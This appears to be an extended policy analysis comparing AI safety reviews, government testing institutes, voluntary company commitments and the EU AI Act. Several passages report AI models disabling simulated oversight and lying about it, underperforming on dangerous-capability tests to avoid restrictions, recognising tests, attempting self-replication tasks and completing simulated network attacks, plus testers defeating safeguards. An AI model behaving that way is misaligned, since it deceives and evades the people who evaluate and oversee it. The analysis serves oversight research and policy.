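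Britain voted for the panel but asked its members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The preliminary report says only that its text represents a broad consensus. According to The National, Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific agreement. This requirement protects the panel from the charge that a few alarmed members wrote the report, but it could also keep out a well-founded warning that most members don't yet accept. The International AI Safety Report can more easily include a minority view, because it can describe a disagreement without resolving it.

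The two reviews aren't independent. Bengio works on both, and so do Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for some of its most important claims, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. When the two agree, a government should give this rather less weight than two separate confirmations.

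### Loss of control and the state of the safeguards

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly than the Bletchley organisers did, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this could happen only if a system is capable of undermining human control, it tends to use that capability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. A model that could evade monitoring, for example, would be much less dangerous if it had no access to the internet or other computers.

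They judge that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In laboratory experiments, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also lost track of long tasks. The writers report that experts disagree sharply about the future. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others believe that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

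The United Nations panel sounds more worried. Its members write that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is or describe the disagreement among experts.

The body with the stricter rule on consensus produced the more alarming text, partly because agents improved quickly in the five months between the reports. The other reason is probably that the two texts make different kinds of claim. Ressa summed up the panel's view as "control is not guaranteed", and a scientist can accept that whether she puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand or one in three. Forty people will agree on that much sooner than on a probability. But a government deciding how much to spend on the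 problem, or how long to delay a model, needs at least a rough probability, and neither review provides one.

The reviews are closer on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find that safeguards are improving and that it has become harder to get harmful answers out of a model. Users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues favour several layers of protection. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. In practice, the failures may well be related. If the same rephrasing gets past both the model's training and the classifier that screens its answers, the classifier adds little.

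The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its members think developers are best able to prevent misuse of models that stay on the company's own servers, but they call even that ability "currently insufficient". They think developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall them. A government that relies on companies' safeguards therefore has incomplete protection against misuse, and almost none when the model is open-weight.

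### Evidence that comes too late

The UN panel's warning about waiting for conclusive evidence is part of what both groups of scientists call the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good rules, but AI changes faster than researchers can gather it.

By the time a government passes a law on AI, the evidence behind it may come from much weaker systems than the latest ones. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a government took two years to collect evidence and pass a law, that length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate (2 to the power 24/7) and 64-fold at the faster one (2 to the power 6).

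The reviews have the same delay. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 covers research published before December 2025, and estimates that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports, which should shorten the delay, but researchers still have to do the research before a brief can cover it.

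Rules made early can become outdated, a risk that Bengio and colleagues emphasise more than the panel does. For example, some laws set thresholds for the compute used to train a model. Developers found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more compute when answering, which those thresholds don't count, so the laws began to miss some of what they were meant to cover.

The risk from biological weapons is the hardest to assess. The United Nations panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The most convincing evidence would be an attack, so it makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive. Several companies did so in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such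 weapons.

A government could make this a general rule by requiring safeguards unless a developer can show that the danger is absent. The rule would sometimes impose unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, but that mistake would be fairly easy to correct. The rule would also depend heavily on the tests.

### How an institute gets and tests a model

AI safety institutes still have to start by asking companies for access to their models, as they did at the time of the Bletchley testing statement. This is true of the UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

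Usually the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets the institute send it requests. The testers may get an early version, and sometimes one with the safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards lets them learn what the model is capable of, which is also what a thief who stole the weights could do with it. They can learn how much of this an ordinary user could obtain by testing the model with its safeguards on.

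The simplest tests are sets of questions, for example on laboratory problems in biology. For agents, the institute builds an isolated computer environment, gives the model a goal and some tools, and records how far it gets. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from the British institute on the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did well at tasks related to obtaining computing power but had mixed results on the others. Models of that period couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent servers. Testers also attack a model's safeguards directly and measure how long it takes to get round them.

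The company normally sees the results first, so that it can fix problems before release. The institute can also brief its own government. The public gets whatever the institute publishes, along with any summary the company puts in its system card. There are good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help people who want to do so. But secrecy also makes it difficult for other governments to judge a model that will soon be in their countries.

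### The network of institutes

The Seoul Declaration's annex on safety science led to a network of institutes that could share methods and results. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes, but it describes the network's work quite accurately. China isn't a member, although it has most of the frontier developers outside the United States.

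In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on answering from a supplied text without making things up, and on use in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score. This matters for any future agreement, because if two governments test the same model against the same threshold and only one finds that the model has crossed it, they need to know whether the result reflects the model or the way the test was set up.

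The second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check them. The United Nations panel similarly says that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text. A government in East Africa therefore can't assume that a model which passed its tests in English is equally safe in Kiswahili. A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity.

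The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download. This made cooperation easy, because no company had to trust ten governments with an unreleased product. It also means the network has mostly improved testing methods, while tests of unreleased frontier models still involve only the developer and one or two institutes.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The British institute's work on cyberattacks shows how much a government test can add. The institute built a simulated company network and had models try to take it over, a task that requires 32 steps in sequence and that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used this simulation to track progress over 18 months. With the same limit on how much text a model could process, the average number of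 completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

In April 2026 the institute reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a limit ten times as high. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 under the same conditions. Later that month the institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

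The results suggest that two companies reached roughly the same capability within weeks of each other. Each model had only ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for Mythos and from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the results don't establish that Mythos was the more dangerous model.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't mean that either model could take over a real company's network three times in ten. The institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. But evidence from outside the simulation also pointed to a large advance. The United Nations panel reports that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, when its developer,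 Mozilla, was using advanced models to find flaws.

The institute's testing has had less visible effect on the companies' decisions. About a week before the institute published its results, Anthropic announced that it would keep Mythos Preview from general release and offer it to selected organisations for defensive work. There is no public sign that the findings changed this decision, but they gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's account of the model. That was valuable because a company can also promote its product by calling it too dangerous to sell.

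OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards to block malicious requests. The two companies judged the risk differently, so they made opposite decisions about releasing models with nearly the same result on the same government test. The institute's work did lead OpenAI to make several changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours of expert work, its testers had found a single method that defeated them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version of the safeguards worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

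That episode is probably typical of what these institutes can do at present. They can find a serious flaw that the company missed and get it to respond, but they can't insist on checking the fix before the model goes on sale.

### What the tests can miss

Short testing periods can cause testers to miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a certain attack, which would be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%, so a tester with time for only ten attempts would miss the capability about a third of the time. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%.

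Testers also need time to find out the most a model can do. Folkerts and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the limit on how much text a model could process raised the number of steps it completed by up to 59%. An institute that gets a model a few days before release may have to choose between trying a few tasks thoroughly and many badly, while an attacker can spend months on a single task.

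Some models behave differently when someone is testing them, and more time wouldn't solve that problem. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test questions as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one such experiment, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the possibility that it should "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". Researchers can reduce this behaviour by training against it, but some of that training has instead produced models whose outputs are harder to monitor.

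Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something dangerous in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 20% × 5%, or 1%, of them. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of the 1% but wouldn't reveal the 5%. It's uncertain how far the laboratory results carry over to ordinary use, but a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it was when models couldn't tell tests from real use.

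One remedy is to look inside the model for signs that it is concealing something. The United Nations panel mentions classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check such a classifier on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than most evaluators get. Another remedy is to keep measuring after release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. The difference would have shown up only in conversations like those of real users, and the records of real users' conversations belong to the companies.

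Relying on company data is a problem before release too. The United Nations panel observes that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. This can mislead even when the companies are honest. If a developer shares results only for the dangers it has thought of, an institute will learn little about any others. Developers also keep models for internal use that are more capable than the ones they sell. An institute that gets access shortly before a public release may see such a model months after the company's staff started working with it.

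All of this would matter less if companies had to provide what an institute asked for. A few legislatures have begun to require some disclosure or access, but most pre-release testing still depends on the company's consent. An institute that publishes a damaging result just before a launch risks getting the next model a little later, for a shorter time, or not at all. There is no public evidence that the British institute has softened a report to protect its access, though it would be hard for an outsider to know.

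The panel contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is standard. In those industries the manufacturer still runs most of the tests and pays for them, as AI companies do. But a drug company that withholds its data doesn't get permission to sell the drug, whereas an AI company that declines to let an institute test its model can usually release it anyway.

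## Getting companies to keep promises made to governments

A government that can't order an AI company to do something can still ask it for a promise. Governments have asked for many since 2023, and the leading American companies have mostly agreed. Finding out whether the companies kept their promises is harder, because few specify what keeping them would involve or who would check.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

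The most demanding of these promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit. The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first sixteen companies to agree. They included the best-known American developers, along with Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

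Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

That last promise covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue their own work. Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

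Each company chooses its own thresholds, which is the weakness of the commitments. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve the thresholds. The company also decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. The commitments say that thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, but there has been little to align with because governments dropped their plan for shared thresholds before the Paris summit.

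The companies' thresholds for biological weapons differ enough that the same model could be above one company's threshold and below another's. Suppose a new model gives a biology student real help in making a known pathogen, but a rival's model already on sale gives the same help. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the new model would count as High. Meta's threshold at the time depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta could reasonably have decided that the same model was below it. Cohere's framework covered matters such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but not biological weapons.

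Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that comparison with rivals can also let standards slip across the whole industry. Suppose every company calls a model intolerable only if it gives an attacker 10 points more help than the best model already on sale. Two companies take turns releasing models, each 9 points above the last. After ten releases, an attacker gets 90 points more help than at the start, and neither company has crossed its threshold.

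### Who has published a framework

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found that only four companies had published a safety framework. METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

Eight companies published frameworks in the six months around the deadline, and no others did in the next nine months. The deadline probably helped, since it gave companies a date on which journalists and ministers would ask for their frameworks. Once the date had passed and the summits had moved on to other subjects, the remaining companies had much less reason to hurry.

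METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no frontier safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, for a total of eight of the twenty signatories. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and five of the seventeen from elsewhere.

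The newest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them signed in Seoul, and two of those, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. The index doesn't cover the other six companies on the list of eight, so twelve out of twenty remains the best available count.

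Some of the eight have a partial excuse, because the commitments apply only to frontier models and a company that builds nothing so capable might say it has nothing to report. This is less convincing for Mistral and Z.ai, which present themselves as serious competitors. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that the public can't see, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

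Chinese companies have a similar record on promises made at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before release and test them throughout their use. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen developers had published results from their risk evaluations. The others may have tested privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did for some dangers.

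### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can word its framework so loosely that it could hardly break it. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them and still comply. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI measured how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for using internal auditors.

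These scores are low, but the standard is high. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and some of the equivalents for AI don't exist yet. It is more useful to compare AI companies with each other. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them. Better governance requires no scientific breakthrough, so most companies could improve quickly if they wanted to.

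The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document says. There is some evidence that companies follow their frameworks. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons. But outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies say. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that most of its framework was fully in operation. The institute gives Meta the same status and describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting theirs into practice.

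The institute's letter grades deserve some caution because it campaigns on AI risk and gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its factual findings are more useful. For example, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, of which Anthropic's is the best known.

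This does not obviously break the Seoul promise, because the commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve" if it explains the change in public, as Anthropic did. A company would clearly be in breach if it went ahead with a model it judged to be above its own threshold. But the company both sets the threshold and judges whether a model exceeds it, so it would more or less have to announce the breach itself.

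### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

The fullest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

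Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. A company got 1 point on a question if documents it had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done the thing in question, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

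The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

| What the company's public documents had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
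| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its adversarial testing covers all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company describes what its models can do, which it would do anyway to sell them. Far fewer show evidence of measures that don't attract customers. They scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or 8 of the 48 available points, with eleven companies scoring zero.

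A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence. A company could guard its model weights very well and not disclose how, for fear of helping thieves. Some of the sixteen also develop few models of their own, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. But for each of the three points on weight security, at least one company published enough evidence to meet it, so secrecy can't excuse all the zeros.

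A score of 1 can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The highest score for any commitment, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is partly inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%.

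The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The first group may have taken the promises more seriously, but most of them were large developers that already had safety teams and published a great deal, so they might have scored nearly as well without promising anything. Finding out would require knowing what the companies were doing before they signed. The study proposes that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they have done about each part of it.

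### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through a series of talks named after Hiroshima. Its eleven points cover subjects such as risk management, security, data protection and public reporting. Individual companies had signed the White House commitments but did not sign this code, so at first there was no way to tell which of them were following it.

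The reporting scheme began in February 2025. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire on seven areas of their safety work, including how they assess risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Because every company gets the same questions, readers can compare companies without searching through hundreds of blog posts and technical papers, which Wang and colleagues had to do.

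Participation is voluntary and rather patchy. The Future of Life Institute found that three of the nine companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had given substantive answers. Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted nothing, although all three are based in G7 countries. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai hadn't reported either, but they are based in China, which isn't in the G7.

According to the institute, the system relies on the public to check companies' answers. A company that publishes a false answer risks its reputation if somebody finds out. That may work for claims outsiders can test, such as whether the company pays people who report flaws, but it works badly for claims about who inside the company can copy the weights. A company can also avoid the risk by not filling in the questionnaire, and the three companies from G7 countries that did this seem to have faced few consequences.

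Promises to share information privately are even harder to check. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the forum announced that they had done so. It didn't say which companies had shared information or what kind. There may be good security reasons for that, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether members shared a lot or very little.

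### An auditor in the White House accord

The Trump administration obtained its own set of promises on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

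- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor is an advance on 2023, when the White House collected eight commitments but created no means of monitoring them. It also goes further than the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to have outsiders test their models for dangers. They agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would check that they kept to their frameworks. An auditor with access to a company's systems could settle questions that Wang and colleagues had to leave open, such as whether a company that publishes nothing about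 its security has security measures in place.

How much the auditor can achieve depends on details that the accord leaves out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a method of testing. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor has to report that it works, even if the public would have wanted 99%.

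The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the audit clause sets no date for the first audit. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### Rewriting a promise so that an outsider can check it

Better wording would solve part of the problem, even without a law. In Seoul, companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Buying one new lock for a server room would count as investing in security. The table compares this promise with a stricter version, whose numbers and dates are only examples.

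| | Promise made in Seoul | Version that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Organisations" | The company's head of security, and an auditor chosen by the home government's AI safety institute |
| Action | Invest in safeguards | The auditor spends six weeks trying to copy the weights of the company's most capable model, first from outside and then with an ordinary employee's access |
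| Date | None | By 30 June 2027, and every year after that |
| Evidence | None | Within 30 days, the company publishes the auditor's signed statement of whether the attempt succeeded and how many people can copy the weights; the institute gets the full report |
| Consequence | None | If the attempt succeeds or the statement is late, the company releases no new model until a repeat attempt fails |

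The main gain from the new wording is that a company that has published nothing by 30 July 2027 has broken its promise, and anyone with an internet connection can see that. Under the Seoul wording, a company that publishes nothing might still be keeping its promise. The consequence of a breach is a halt to releases rather than to training, because outsiders can easily see a release but can't see a training run.

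The new wording also addresses the reasonable worry about helping thieves, because the public learns whether the defences held and how many people have access, while only the institute gets the details. The six companies in the White House accord have already agreed to work with an outside auditor, so they would mainly be accepting that the government chooses the auditor, along with the deadline, the published result and the halt.

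The stricter version has drawbacks. A six-week test is weak evidence that the company could resist a foreign intelligence service that has years to try. The company might also concentrate on passing the test and neglect weaknesses the auditor is unlikely to look for. And it could still break the promise, since clear wording makes a breach obvious but not illegal. If an auditor copied the weights a week before an important launch, the company might well release the model anyway and accept some bad publicity.

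### What voluntary promises are good for

The usual defence of voluntary promises is that governments can get them quickly. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made the Seoul commitments on a single day, years before any treaty could have covered them all. No national parliament could have imposed the same duties on all of these companies, which included a Chinese one although China's government endorsed none of the summit's texts.

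The evidence partly supports this defence. Most signatories published a framework, and most of those frameworks came out close to the deadline. A voluntary promise can evidently get a company to write a document by a certain date, but such promises have had much less effect on what the document contains.

Defenders also say that voluntary rules let companies experiment while nobody knows which rules work. Twelve frameworks with different thresholds can teach regulators more than one that officials wrote too early. The 54% score that a company could reach by copying its peers supports this, because it shows that companies have already found workable versions of many good practices. But an experiment is useful only if people can see the results. Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without recording the changes or clearly justifying them. This makes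 it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can become law. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, so legislators had real examples to work from when California, New York and the EU wrote requirements for them into law or official codes. That is a considerable achievement for promises that carried no penalty. Writing these requirements would have been harder if governments had waited for agreement on a perfect rule.

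Promises can also delay a law. A government that doesn't want to regulate can point to a signed accord as proof that the problem is being handled. Trump did roughly this in September 2026 when he told companies to police themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. It's hard to say which effect is stronger in general. In Europe and some American states, laws followed the promises, but the federal government has collected promises from AI companies since 2023 without passing a comprehensive AI law.

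How much a company must give up to keep a promise seems to matter more than how many companies sign it. Companies readily describe their models' abilities and publish frameworks, which requires them to give up little and helps their reputation. They have been much less willing to commit to stopping when rivals don't, and a promise would have to hold in that situation to replace a law. Voluntary promises are therefore most useful as first drafts of laws. The White House accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But a law that copied the accord's sentence about auditors word for word would still let the company choose the auditor and decide what "as intended" means.

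## Making limits legally binding

A company can break the White House accord or the promise it made in Seoul without breaking any law. Governments that want to bind companies in more than one country can negotiate a treaty, which each state then writes into its own law, or share a lawmaker, as the members of the European Union do. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI isn't in force yet, but the European Commission can already fine a frontier developer under the EU's AI Act.

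### From a political text to a legal duty

A treaty has to get through five steps before it changes what a company must do, and it can stall at any of them.

| Step | What happens | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Governments agree on a text | An important government refuses a clause, or accepts it only after the others have weakened it |
| Signature | A government signals that it intends to join, usually without being bound yet | It signs for the publicity and goes no further |
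| Ratification | The state consents to be bound, often after a vote in parliament | The vote fails, or a new government loses interest |
| Entry into force | The treaty begins to bind those who ratified it, once there are enough of them | Too few ratify |
| Domestic law | Parliament writes rules for companies and gives an authority the power to enforce them | The rules come late, or the authority has no inspectors |

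In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can block it if all 100 vote. Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new Congress may be friendlier to AI legislation, but the Senate can't approve a treaty that Trump refuses to submit.

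### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence over two years with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States (TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention opened for signature in September 2024.

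By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three of the fifteen member states that have signed. The convention would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the last ratification needed came on 10 January 2027, that date would be 1 May.

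Even willing governments have been slow to ratify the convention. The European Parliament backed it by 455 votes to 101 (SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*), but the EU took 20 months to ratify it after signing. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and must now analyse the convention and align its national law with it before ratifying (Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*). The United States signed under President Biden, but the current administration rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to ratify.

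The convention wouldn't limit frontier AI even if it were in force. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, to give people remedies when AI harms their rights, and to manage the risks. It has no threshold for compute or capability, and it doesn't require states to ban any uses, only to assess whether some need a ban.

The convention is weaker still on private companies. Its full obligations cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to these companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so its ratification gave OpenAI no important new duty in Europe.

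The convention also has wide exemptions. States needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. It also doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test in which AI agents broke into a hospital's patient records, but it's less clear that it would cover one in which they broke into a software company.

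Supporters can reasonably answer that a framework convention is meant to be general and that its parties can add stricter agreements later. But negotiations began in 2022, and this first, undemanding stage isn't finished.

### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU's 27 members avoided most of these steps because they had agreed decades earlier to be bound by laws they make together. They adopted the AI Act in 2024 and gave the European Commission, rather than national regulators, the job of enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

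Those rules have two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of all such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons (Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*), and report serious incidents.

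Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, which helps them show that they comply with the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still obey the law and show its compliance some other way, and the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more questions.

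Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access to the source code and appoint outside experts.
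3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

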